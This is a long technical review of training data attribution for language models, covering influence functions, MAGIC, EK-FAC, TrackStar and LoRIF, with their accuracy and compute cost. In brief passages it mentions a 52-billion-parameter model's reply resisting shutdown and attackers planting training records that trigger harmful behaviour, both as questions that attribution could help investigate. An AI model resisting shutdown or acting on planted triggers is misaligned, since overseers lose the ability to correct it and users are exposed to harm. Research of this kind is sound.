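In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (May 2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues investigated why faster path-following methods make mistakes. They tested the methods' predictions by leaving one example out of a single training step, replaying the rest of the run, and measuring the change in loss.

The largest avoidable error was using a formula for the wrong optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of earlier gradients and uses them to scale each parameter's next step. Removing an example changes those averages, and so affects later steps in a way that the older formula leaves out. The researchers derived a version for AdamW and compared its rank correlation with the retraining results:

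| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, further pre-training | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further pre-training | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

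The corrected formula was better every time but still inaccurate at higher learning rates. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the straight-line approximation. Each step adds a small error that grows with the learning rate, and these errors accumulate until the end of training. Predictions were nearly perfect for examples from the last few steps and much worse for examples from early in the run. Lower learning rates help, but developers choose the learning rate to make the model learn well and are unlikely to change it to make attribution easier.

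The straight-line approximation may not cause all of the error. MAGIC relies on it too, and is far more accurate in the settings tested so far. The AdamW formula also approximates the curvature, and for the language models it follows only a random selection of the parameters to save memory. Deng and colleagues did not analyse MAGIC, so their results do not separate these sources of error.

They also found a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. On two small image classifiers, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error. If it also works for language models, an investigator could tell which scores to distrust. That would be valuable even if the scores did not improve.

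Exact calculation does not solve the problem for a full pre-training run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. When they applied MAGIC to the smaller model's whole run, the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% multiplies a number by about 10⁵³, far more than the number formats commonly used in training can hold. As a result, 45% of the scores were not finite.

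The researchers repeated the calculation with a limit on the size of the gradient, which made every score finite but not accurate. The two runs had linear datamodeling scores of 0.22 and 0.17. With 12 subsets per run, the researchers could not distinguish either score from chance.

Short sections of training gave much better results. Lee and colleagues analysed the 100 steps after each of four saved points in the larger model's training, and the median scores were between 0.86 and 0.99. The lowest came from the section where the model was starting to solve the test's arithmetic problems. This is a drawback for safety research, where the moment a new ability appears is often the most interesting. The score for a 400-step section of the smaller model's training was −0.08, but the researchers had also changed the number of examples per step, so the section's length may not be the only reason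 for the low score.

Local scores can be accurate and still mislead about how much a type of data contributes. In the short sections, worked examples of arithmetic appeared at more than twice their expected rate among the most helpful 5% of the data, and about as often among the most harmful 5%, so their average score was close to zero. But when Lee and colleagues removed worked examples from a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of random data. The local scores correctly showed that worked examples had large effects, but their average would have suggested that the model didn't need those examples.

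### Do the methods agree?

Researchers can also compare attribution methods with one another, which requires no retraining with data removed. If two methods rank the same data very differently for the same query, at least one of them must be poor at predicting the effect of removing data. Agreement would not prove that the methods are right, because they could share an error.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compares 12 methods on models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The methods use gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or word overlap. The researchers fine-tuned seven base models on each of five datasets and ranked 1,000 training documents with every method.

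Different kinds of methods mostly disagreed, whichever model the researchers used. Even gradient-based methods did not consistently agree with each other. Adding an approximate inverse Hessian to a gradient method produced a ranking that had negligible rank correlation with the original.

The researchers argue that methods may still agree about individual pairs of documents. For each query, they fitted a simple rule that used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. The rule often succeeded within a family of methods, including for gradient methods with and without the Hessian. But the fitted rule can also reverse a ranking, so it would work perfectly for two methods that put the documents in exactly opposite orders, even though they disagree completely about which documents helped. This may explain how predictions could succeed when the rankings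 were uncorrelated, and it makes the test weak evidence that one method can replace another.

The researchers also read the documents that four of the methods ranked as most similar. Matching by shared words often picked up repeated phrases from the prompt templates. The gradient and activation methods sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cut-off date, though the two have little in common except that the model gives a standard reply instead of doing a task. Only retraining could show whether the cut-off examples are errors, as they might seem to someone tracing a refusal, or a sign that the model learned both kinds of reply in a similar way.

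### What nobody can afford to check

The evidence depends heavily on the size of the model and the stage of training:

| Model and stage | Method | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 million parameters, fine-tuning (Chen and colleagues) | MAGIC | Retraining without random 1% subsets | 0.995 |
| 2 billion, fine-tuning with LoRA (Ilyas and Engstrom) | MAGIC | Retraining without random 1% subsets | 0.97 |
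| 1 billion, fine-tuning (Deng and colleagues) | AdamW formula | Leaving an example out of one step | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| 152 million, 100 steps of pre-training (Lee and colleagues) | MAGIC | Retraining that section without random subsets | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| 86 million, all of pre-training (Lee and colleagues) | MAGIC with limited gradients | Retraining without random subsets | 0.17 to 0.22 |
| 810 million, pre-training (Grosse and colleagues) | Influence functions | A model held close to its final parameters | No retraining |
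| 52 billion, pre-training (Grosse and colleagues) | Influence functions | None | Unknown |

For fine-tuning, researchers can often run the missing checks. Someone who can fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on a few hundred examples can usually do it a hundred times, so studies of post-training that report only plausible-looking examples deserve little trust. The main uncertainty is whether success on small, simple fine-tuning sets carries over to the post-training of commercial models, which has several stages and often includes reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the settings where they don't know whether their findings apply.

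The full test is impractical for pre-training. A linear datamodeling score based on 300 subsets requires 300 complete training runs, and a developer of the largest models would struggle to justify even one extra run for this purpose. The developer could instead run the short-section test, restarting from a checkpoint and training for another 100 steps with and without some of the data. That would be possible for a very large model but would only check the short-term effects of the data in that section. It could not show whether a passage from early in training still affected the finished model.

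Retraining tests on small models may not show how accurate the estimates are for large ones. As the models grew, the passages that influence functions identified for the shutdown reply went from sharing its words to sharing its ideas, and the accuracy of the estimates could change with size too. Finding out whether science fiction about reluctant computers caused the 52-billion-parameter model's reply would require removing those stories and repeating all of pre-training, probably more than once.

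## Is there always a source to find?

Even if a developer could afford all of those training runs and learned the exact effect of every document, they might find that no single document made a noticeable difference to the model's behaviour.

*LMD3* (2024), a paper on how language models depend on the density of their training data, uses the term "data attribution hypothesis" for the belief that a specific set of training examples is responsible for a specific behaviour. The hypothesis implicitly assumes that this set is small compared with the whole dataset. If the set is large, removing one example may change the model less than random variation in training does, or the remaining examples may make up for the loss.

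### One example against the noise

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) measured how often the effect of one training example stands out from random differences between training runs.

There may not always be a source to find, because the effect of one example can be much smaller than the variation between training runs. Suppose leaving out an example raises the loss on a query by 0.01 on average, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. A researcher who trains one model with the example and one without it would get the sign of the effect wrong about 47% of the time. Reducing the standard error to a third of the effect would take 1,800 models of each kind.

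Nguyen and colleagues used image classifiers small enough that they could leave out each training image in turn and measure how the loss changed on every test image. They did this for a dataset of handwritten digits, with 150 training images and 900 test images (135,000 pairs), and a dataset of photographs, with 500 of each (250,000 pairs).

For each version of the data, they trained the model ten times and saved five snapshots near the end of each run. They could then compare 50 models trained with an image to 50 trained without it. A statistical test gave each pair a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the image had no effect. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call an effect real. These are the averages over all pairs:

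| What varied between runs | Mean p-value, digits | Mean p-value, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Order of the data only | 0.025 | 0.487 |

The p-values in the table come from retraining, so they measure noise in the correct answers, not errors in an attribution method. More complex models were noisier. When only the order of the digits varied, the mean p-value was 0.025 for a two-layer network, 0.370 for a three-layer network, and 0.786 for a vision transformer fine-tuned with LoRA. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't avoid the problem, even though every run starts from the same parameters.

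In some pairs, which were called stable, the training image had a consistent effect on the test image across runs. Nguyen and colleagues found stable pairs in most of their experiments but describe them as rare. They give no overall percentage, and the share varied a lot. With the two-layer network and fixed starting parameters, almost every training digit had a consistent effect on every test digit.

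They recommend trusting attribution only for stable pairs. This is sensible but hard to apply, because identifying a stable pair takes the repeated training that attribution is supposed to avoid. The faster methods were poor substitutes because they did not identify the same low-noise pairs as retraining. One, which compares only the directions of two gradients, had a mean p-value of 0.003 on the digits, while retraining gave 0.331. An attribution score can therefore stay the same across runs even when the real effect varies.

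The experiments covered only small image classifiers, but the objection is probably stronger for pre-training, where one document is a far smaller share of the data than one image out of 150.

### Predicting many models instead of one

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) reply that attribution should account for the noise. They treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. Attribution should then predict how removing an example changes that distribution rather than a single model.

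On this view, a method can be right even if it fails to match a few retrained models. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution only slightly, and a few retrained models are too small a sample to reveal the shift. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy".

Their definition also captures effects that an average would miss. Let P be the distribution of the measured quantity over many runs on the full data, and P₋z the distribution when example z is left out of the data. The influence of z is some measure of the difference between P and P₋z. This could be the difference in their means, which most earlier work used, or the difference in their variances. It could also be the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other.

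For example, suppose that without a certain document, every training run produces a model that gives a harmful reply 50% of the time. With the document, half of the runs produce models with a rate of 10%, and the other half produce models with a rate of 90%. The mean is 50% in both cases, so the document has no average effect. But the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 40 percentage points, and a developer who tested one model trained with the document could be badly wrong about the next.

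Mlodozeniec and colleagues showed such a difference on a toy regression problem. The data point that changed the distribution most when removed was different from the one that moved the average prediction most. Removing it hardly moved the average but made the retrained models disagree much more.

They also justified influence functions mathematically without assuming a single best setting of the parameters. They proved that if training settles at any local minimum, and some technical conditions hold, unrolled differentiation gradually approaches the influence function, except in directions where the loss is flat. A researcher could then train several models, shift each one's parameters by the amount the influence function gives, and treat the results as approximate draws from the distribution of models trained without the example. On a small regression task that involved predicting the strength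 of concrete, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 90% late in training.

The demonstrations were all small, and this approach may not provide the information an investigator needs. A distribution describes what a training process tends to produce, which is useful for planning the next model. MAGIC predicts the result of a particular run, so it is better for investigating a model that has already been released. Neither approach can find a large effect if the document had little effect on the model.

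### Attribution decay

Zheng Dai and David Gifford tested whether individual sources matter in image generators. They published their results in *Nature Communications* in August 2026, and MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes the work. They studied diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by repeatedly predicting the noise and removing a little of it.

To avoid retraining, Dai and Gifford built generators from which they could remove a source exactly. Each generator is an ensemble of smaller diffusion models that see different but overlapping parts of the data. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, explain how to divide the data. Every source, which could be one image or all the work of one artist, goes to its own combination of models, and every combination has the same size. Four models are enough for six sources:

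| Source | Models trained on it | Models left after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| B | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| C | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| D | 2 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
| E | 2 and 4 | 1 and 3 |
| F | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 |

Removing source A means switching off models 1 and 2. None of the remaining models was trained on A, but every other source was used to train at least one of them. The number of models needed grows very slowly with the number of sources. With 22 models, giving each source a different set of 11 allows for up to 705,432 sources.

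The ensemble generates an image by averaging its models' predictions of the noise. The researchers then regenerate the image from the same starting noise once for each source, leaving out the models trained on that source. The counterfactual radius is the distance between the original image and the most different of these alternatives, so it measures the most that removing any one source changes the image.

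Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on datasets from seven public collections, ranging in size from 256 to 162,770 images. The radius shrank as the datasets grew, following an inverse power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by the same proportion. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay. According to MIT, at large scales it is often possible to remove any one image, everything by one artist, or every photograph of one person without changing the result. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) shows one such test, which left out each artist in turn from a model trained on public-domain work by 744 artists.

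The main concern about this method is that an ensemble may depend less on individual images than an ordinary generator does, because it averages many models. Dai and Gifford therefore trained 1,282 separate models at a small scale, and the decay appeared there too. It also appeared when they removed the same fraction of the data from datasets of different sizes. Switching off models also removes some of what the ensemble learned from other sources. This makes an unchanged image more convincing, because it stayed the same after a larger change than the loss of one source.

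Dai and Gifford call an image "unattributable" only if its radius is exactly zero, which can happen when the output is discrete, as in their pictures of digits made only of black and white pixels. Text is discrete too, so a language model could write exactly the same sentence without a certain document in its training data. But the probability of that sentence could still have changed, and most attribution methods for language models measure probabilities or losses.

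Nobody has shown that attribution decay occurs in language models, and MIT calls this an open question. Even for images, the gap in scale is wide. A commentary on the website Kaptur points out that commercial image generators train on around a billion images, thousands of times more than the largest ensemble did. It adds that these generators still produce near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs. A near-copy has an obvious source, so attribution can still work for memorised examples even if it fails for most outputs.

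### A fact in a thousand documents

Dai argues that a piece of data did not affect the output if removing it leaves the output unchanged. If this is true of every piece, he thinks it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. This is reasonable for individual pieces, but the output can still have a source in the data, because many pieces can be responsible together, like the articles about Marie Curie's birthplace.

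Suppose 1,000 documents state the same fact, and each has an independent 1% chance of teaching it to the model. If the model trains on k of them, the probability that it learns the fact is 1 − 0.99ᵏ.

| Documents removed | Documents left | Probability that the model learns the fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 99.996% |
| 1 | 999 | 99.996% |
| 500 | 500 | 99.3% |
| 900 | 100 | 63.4% |
| 990 | 10 | 9.6% |
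| 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

Removing one document lowers the probability by about 0.00004 percentage points. Adding up 1,000 of these effects gives a predicted fall of only 0.04 points, but removing all the documents together lowers the probability by almost 100 points.

Redundancy also makes the noise problem much worse. If the measured probability varied between runs by just one percentage point, reducing the standard error to the size of the effect would take about a billion runs with the document and a billion without it.

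The design of the image experiments leaves this possibility open. Dai and Gifford say their earlier analysis was limited because they did not remove several sources at once. Kaptur points out that deleting one image file does not delete the work it shows, because a large dataset also contains reproductions, crops and descriptions of that work. Removing everything by one artist is a stronger test, but other artists may have painted similar subjects in a similar style. In that case the generator learned from a genre, so the individual artist was the wrong unit to remove.

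### Attribution to groups

Researchers can instead measure the effect of groups of documents. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* for OLMo 3 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model with public training data. They averaged scores within categories because they consider scores for single documents too noisy to show which parts of the data support which abilities.

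The training data contains about 1.26 billion documents. An existing classification system sorts them by 24 topics, such as literature, and 24 formats, such as news articles, which makes 576 categories, or bins. Ai2, the institute that built OLMo 3, explains that the team sampled about 5.68 million documents across the bins. The researchers estimated each document's influence on the model's answers with a gradient-based method and gave every bin an average score. They did this for four benchmarks:

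| | Social | Science and technology (STEM) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | SocialIQA | ARC-Challenge |
| Knowledge | MMLU Social Sciences | MMLU STEM |

Social reasoning drew on different data from the other skills tested. The bin scores for SocialIQA correlated at most 0.22 with those for any other benchmark, while correlations among the other three were as high as 0.86. Literature and text about social life helped with SocialIQA but hurt performance on the other benchmarks, which benefited most from technical documentation. The contrast between social and STEM subjects was sharper for reasoning than for knowledge.

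Some of this is easy to believe, since stories describe how people treat each other. But the bin with the highest score for SocialIQA contained customer-support text about literature. It's hard to see why such text would teach social reasoning better than every other bin, so the score may be an artefact. The low correlations across all 576 bins are better evidence, because they don't depend on one strange category.

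Matlin and colleagues checked the scores by unlearning, which means training a finished model further to remove what it learned from certain documents. Within each topic, they unlearned the documents with the highest scores for a benchmark and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop after unlearning random documents on the same topic. If the scores were right, unlearning the high-scoring documents should have reduced accuracy more.

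This happened clearly for SocialIQA. The evidence for MMLU STEM was weak, because the difference was significant in one statistical test but not in another. MMLU Social Sciences showed no significant difference. For ARC-Challenge, forgetting the high-scoring documents typically did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones. Matlin and colleagues later repeated the study on two other open models and report that targeted forgetting was selective there too, although the useful topics were different for each model's data.

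The check is only partial for two other reasons. Unlearning changes a model that has already learned from the documents, so the result may differ from a model trained without them. The main comparison was also between documents on the same topic, so it tests whether the scores identify the right documents within a topic such as literature more directly than it tests whether that topic matters more than others.

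Averaging scores helps more with noise than with redundancy. Random errors in thousands of scores tend to cancel out, so the average for a bin can be reliable even when the individual scores are not. But in the example of the 1,000 documents, the average is nearly zero, and measuring it more precisely doesn't change that. Averages can also hide large helpful and harmful effects that cancel out, as they did for the worked arithmetic examples in the study by Lee and colleagues. To deal with redundancy, a researcher has to estimate what would happen if the whole group of documents were removed at once.

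Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, propose a way to do this without retraining. They score a set of examples by how much more uncertain the model would be about the query without that set, and they estimate this using a simpler statistical model in place of the network. For single examples, the scores agree with ordinary influence scores. For sets, varied examples score higher than examples that contribute the same information. A varied set suits someone who wants a short list of influential documents to read, but a developer who wants to remove a fact also needs to find the near-copies.

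### When one document matters

Many safety questions do not require a single source:

| Question | What the answer has to identify |
|---|---|
| Did the model memorise a private or dangerous text? | One document and its copies |
| Did someone plant records that trigger harmful behaviour? | The planted records |
| Did data from an outside supplier cause a fault? | The supplier's dataset |
| Would leaving out a subject prevent a dangerous ability? | All documents on the subject |
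| Did stories about AI lead the model to resist shutdown? | A genre of writing |

The case for attribution to single documents is clearest for memorisation, where a single document is also most likely to have a measurable effect. Matlin and colleagues note that attribution could reveal memorised or sensitive content, so they released only scores for whole bins. They recommend bin-level results for choosing training data and for safety audits, where the aim is to find which kinds of text support an ability.

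Planted records are in between. An attacker may add enough of them that removing any one has no effect, so the investigator has to judge them as a group. But the investigator also has to separate them from the harmless records around them, which a score for a whole topic would not do.

Grouping training data also makes direct tests more practical. A researcher could train a small model 25 times, once on all the data and once without each of 24 topics, without needing an attribution formula. The results would still depend on choosing the right groups. If the researcher removed all fiction about AI, for example, the model could learn the same ideas from reviews, essays and forum posts about those stories.

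## Can attribution be run on the largest models?

Attribution formulas avoid retraining, but applying them to a large model can still take about as much compute as training it. An influence function multiplies the query's gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix, then multiplies the result by the gradient of each training example. Grosse and colleagues explain why both steps take so much compute. Researchers usually did the first with an iterative solver, which could need thousands of iterations, each about as demanding as computing a gradient. The second needs a gradient for every training example under consideration, and researchers typically had to recompute them all for each query.

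Before their 2023 study, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to had 300 million parameters. Researchers have since made the first cost manageable and the second affordable for post-training data. A large company could probably also afford to cover all of a frontier model's pre-training data, but whether the results would be accurate is much less certain.

### Approximating the curvature

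Grosse and colleagues reduced the first cost with EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It relies on a simple pattern in the gradients of neural networks. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, describe it for a linear layer, which multiplies its input a by a matrix of weights. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. At one token, the gradient for the weights is

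g aᵀ,

a table in which every entry is one number from g times one number from a. Two short lists therefore determine the whole table.

EK-FAC starts by treating each layer separately, ignoring curvature between the weights of different layers. Practical methods estimate a layer's curvature by averaging γγᵀ over many tokens, where γ is the layer's gradient written as one long list. Because γ is built from a and g, each γγᵀ equals aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ, where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix.

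The next step assumes that a and g vary independently, so that the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

H ≈ A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of ggᵀ.

This saves a lot of space. One layer of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so it has about 2.4 million weights. The layer's curvature matrix has 5.6 trillion entries, while A and S together have about 10 million.

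EK-FAC then finds the eigenvectors of A and S, the directions that each matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. These eigenvectors are the columns of Q_A and Q_S. Rotating a gradient into these directions reduces the curvature to one number per direction, so inverting the curvature matrix only takes division.

The last step is the correction that gives the method its name. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and that a and g are both 2 for half of the tokens and both 0 for the rest. The average of (ag)² is 8. But a² and g² each have an average of 2, so multiplying the averages gives 4, half the true curvature. EK-FAC keeps the directions it has found but measures the average squared gradient along each one, which gives the correct answer of 8. If V is the query's gradient for the layer, arranged as a table, the product of the inverse curvature and V is approximately

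Q_S [ (Q_Sᵀ V Q_A) ÷ (Λ + λ) ] Q_Aᵀ.

The table Λ holds the measured curvatures, the division is entry by entry, and the small constant λ prevents division by numbers close to zero.

In tests by Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC was about as accurate as an older iterative solver and orders of magnitude faster. This let them study a model with 52 billion parameters, though they analysed only its multilayer perceptron layers, not the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

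### Too many training gradients

EK-FAC doesn't reduce the number of training gradients that must be computed. Grosse and colleagues spread that work across queries by scoring dozens of them in one pass over the data. They also tried selecting candidate passages with a keyword search and computing gradients only for those. This filter can easily discard influential passages, since the ones that most influenced the largest model often had few words in common with the query. Even with these savings, they could search only a fraction of the pre-training data, and they think they probably missed passages more influential than the ones they reported.

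Each new query requires another pass through the data. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) timed this in *LoRIF* on GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. EK-FAC took 20 hours to score 487 queries against about 233,000 training sequences.

Gradient compression avoids the repetition. A researcher computes each training gradient once, projects it (multiplies it by a fixed random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers), and stores the result. To answer a query, the researcher projects the query's gradient with the same matrix and finds the stored lists that match it best.

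This works because random projection preserves dot products on average. Suppose two gradients of length one have a dot product of c, and a plain random projection shortens each to k numbers. The standard error of the estimated dot product is

√((1 + c²) / k).

For unrelated gradients, c is 0, so 16,384 numbers give a standard error of about 0.008. That is small for one comparison, but in a search over a billion unrelated examples, about one would score above 0.047, or six standard errors, by chance. A real but weak influence could be hard to distinguish from these errors, so larger datasets need a longer list for each example, as well as more lists.

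### From TRAK to TrackStar

TRAK, a method from 2023, projects the model's whole gradient as one long list. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) tested how well TRAK finds sentences that state a given fact. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if such a sentence always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second, and so on. TRAK scored 0.401 when each query had only 300 distracting sentences, but 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences for an 8-billion-parameter model.

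Chang and colleagues blame this collapse mainly on TRAK's choice of measured quantity and its failure to rescale the gradients to the same length, rather than on compression. Without rescaling, a few examples with very large gradients can rank near the top for every query.

LoGra (2024) makes the projection itself smaller by shortening a and g separately, using one random matrix for each. It never builds the full table of gradients. In the GPT-2 layer described above, shortening each side to an eighth of its length leaves a 96-by-384 table with 36,864 entries. Projecting the full gradient to that size would take a random matrix with 87 billion entries, whereas LoGra's two matrices have about 1.25 million in total.

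Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, also projects from two sides. Before the projection, it divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical size, which the optimiser recorded during training. Afterwards, it applies an approximate curvature correction that reduces the influence of features the queries share, such as the wording of a question template. It then rescales each vector to length one.

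Researchers applied the attribution method TrackStar to an 8-billion-parameter model and all of its pre-training data, which was 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Earlier studies of models with billions of parameters had traced fewer than 100 outputs and searched only small samples of the data, while this one traced 5,415 facts. Each passage was stored as a list of 65,536 numbers, and the full index took up 87 terabytes. Results for this model were still improving as the lists grew longer, but the researchers ran out of memory.

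### Stated facts and influential text

Chang and colleagues also compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard text-search formula that matches words. They checked whether the top ten passages each method retrieved included one that stated the fact. They also used a test called tail-patching, in which they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

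| Method | Queries with the fact in the top ten | Mean reciprocal rank | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | 2.11 points |

Text search was much better than TrackStar at finding text that stated a fact, but TrackStar was better at finding text that influenced the model's predictions. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the probability the model gave that fact by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

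Some of these results make sense. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and TrackStar's top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the Ethiopian name. Other results look like noise. For a question about where Cadillac was founded, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics.

The tail-patch test favours methods like TrackStar, because a small training step on a passage changes the query's loss by roughly the dot product of the passage's and the query's gradients, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. The test also measures the effect of seeing a passage again at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of never having seen it. Chang and colleagues suspect, for example, that very common facts leave only small gradients because the model learned them early. The comparison is therefore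 good evidence that the most relevant text and the most influential text can differ, but weaker evidence that TrackStar found the passages the model learned the fact from. The difference may also shrink in better models, because TrackStar's top passages stated the relevant fact more often as the models grew and trained for longer.

### Seventy billion parameters

LoRIF compresses LoGra's output further. It replaces each small table with the outer product of two lists, u vᵀ, so the 96-by-384 table can be stored as 480 numbers instead of 36,864. It also shrinks the curvature matrix by keeping only the directions with the greatest curvature.

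Replacing the table loses a lot of information. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a single pair of lists captured 31% to 39% of the sum of the table's squared entries. But the replacement saves enough space to start with a much larger table. On GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues found that quadrupling the size of the table improved LoRIF's accuracy more than keeping four times as many pairs of lists, and took up less space.

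They measured accuracy on GPT-2 small by retraining on random halves of the data and calculating the linear datamodeling score:

| Method | Score | Stored data | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, uncompressed | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large index | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGra | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| LoRIF, small index | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |

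The researchers could not feasibly retrain larger models, so they used a version of the tail-patch test that takes one training step on a batch of top-ranked examples. They searched 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for OLMo-3-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and 3.8 million for Apertus-70B, which has 70 billion.

| Model | Method | Stored data | Time for 1,000 queries | Rise in the response's probability |
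|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGra | 1,639 GiB | 782 seconds | 0.55% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, small index | 81 GiB | 36 seconds | 0.50% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, large index | 647 GiB | 470 seconds | 0.99% |
| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 seconds | 0.18% |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, small index | 334 GiB | 223 seconds | 0.26% |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, large index | 1,335 GiB | 844 seconds | 0.39% |

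Li and colleagues ran LoGra themselves, and its inventors might have got better results with it. The Apertus result still shows that a small team can search millions of examples for a 70-billion-parameter model. It is much weaker evidence that the search finds the right ones. Another language model rated the relevance of LoRIF's top example for each Apertus query on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average rating was 2.9.

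The GPT-2 scores suggest that compression contributes less to the accuracy problem than the underlying estimates do, at least when a large index can be stored. LoRIF's large index kept most of EK-FAC's accuracy, but EK-FAC itself scored only 0.39. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, using 400 retrained models. MAGIC, which follows the whole training run, scored 0.98, while SOURCE scored 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. However, MAGIC can't be reduced to a stored index, because it needs a new backward pass for each query.

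### About a petabyte

Cheng and colleagues estimated in 2024 how much storage a compressed index for a frontier model would need. They assumed 60 billion training sequences and 16,384 numbers for each:

60 billion × 16,384 ≈ 983 trillion numbers.

At one byte per number, that is about one petabyte, or a thousand terabytes. Most software uses more than one byte per number. TrackStar's 87 terabytes work out to four bytes per number if a terabyte is 2⁴⁰ bytes, and storing numbers at that size would raise the estimate to almost four petabytes.

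The estimate depends even more on how the researcher divides the text. Suppose the training data contains 15 trillion tokens:

| Tokens per piece | Number of pieces | Storage at one byte per number | Storage at four bytes per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60 billion | 983 terabytes | 3,932 terabytes |
| 8,192 | 1.8 billion | 30 terabytes | 120 terabytes |

Longer pieces make the index about 33 times smaller, but each stored list then has to represent several pages of text, and thousands of irrelevant words could obscure an important sentence. Chang and colleagues already had trouble with long or repetitive passages, whose small similarities to the query can add up to a high score.

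The number of values per piece is also optimistic. LoRIF's large index for Apertus stored about 377,000 bytes for each example of up to 512 tokens. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would need about 11 petabytes. The small index would need about 2.8 petabytes but was less accurate.

Dividing the text differently does not change the compute much, because the model still has to process every token. Cheng and colleagues estimate that building the index takes about as much compute as one pass through the training data. LoRIF's measurements allow a second estimate. Building its large Apertus index took 200 hours on two GPUs (the chips that train AI models), for at most 1.9 billion tokens. If the time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, 15 trillion tokens would take at least 3 million GPU-hours, or about 13 days on 10,000 GPUs. A leading AI company could do this for an important model,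 but would not want to repeat it for every experiment.

Searching the index is a smaller problem. At LoGra's speed on its OLMo index, one machine would take about five days to scan 983 terabytes. A hundred machines could do it in a little over an hour, and one scan can serve a thousand queries. Approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only the most promising part of an index, would be faster but could miss matches.

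Cheng and colleagues suggest that a developer could avoid the extra pass by saving compressed versions of the gradients that pre-training computes anyway. These gradients would be taken at the model's parameters at that point in training, whereas influence functions require gradients at the final parameters. The difference could be an advantage for methods that follow the training run.

### Why post-training data are cheaper

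Attribution takes fewer resources when there are fewer examples. Apertus has 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, about one sixteen-thousandth of 60 billion. Storing 65,536 four-byte numbers for each would take about one terabyte, which fits on a single drive.

A researcher can use the savings to improve accuracy. Cheng and colleagues mention compressing the gradients less and comparing the query with every example instead of using an approximate search.

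Post-training data can be quick to process. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compressed the gradients of all 939,343 examples in a post-training dataset in about an hour on eight GPUs. It used LoRIF without the curvature correction, because it only needed to rank examples. It also computed gradients for only the model's last four blocks of layers, which cut the time by about 92%.

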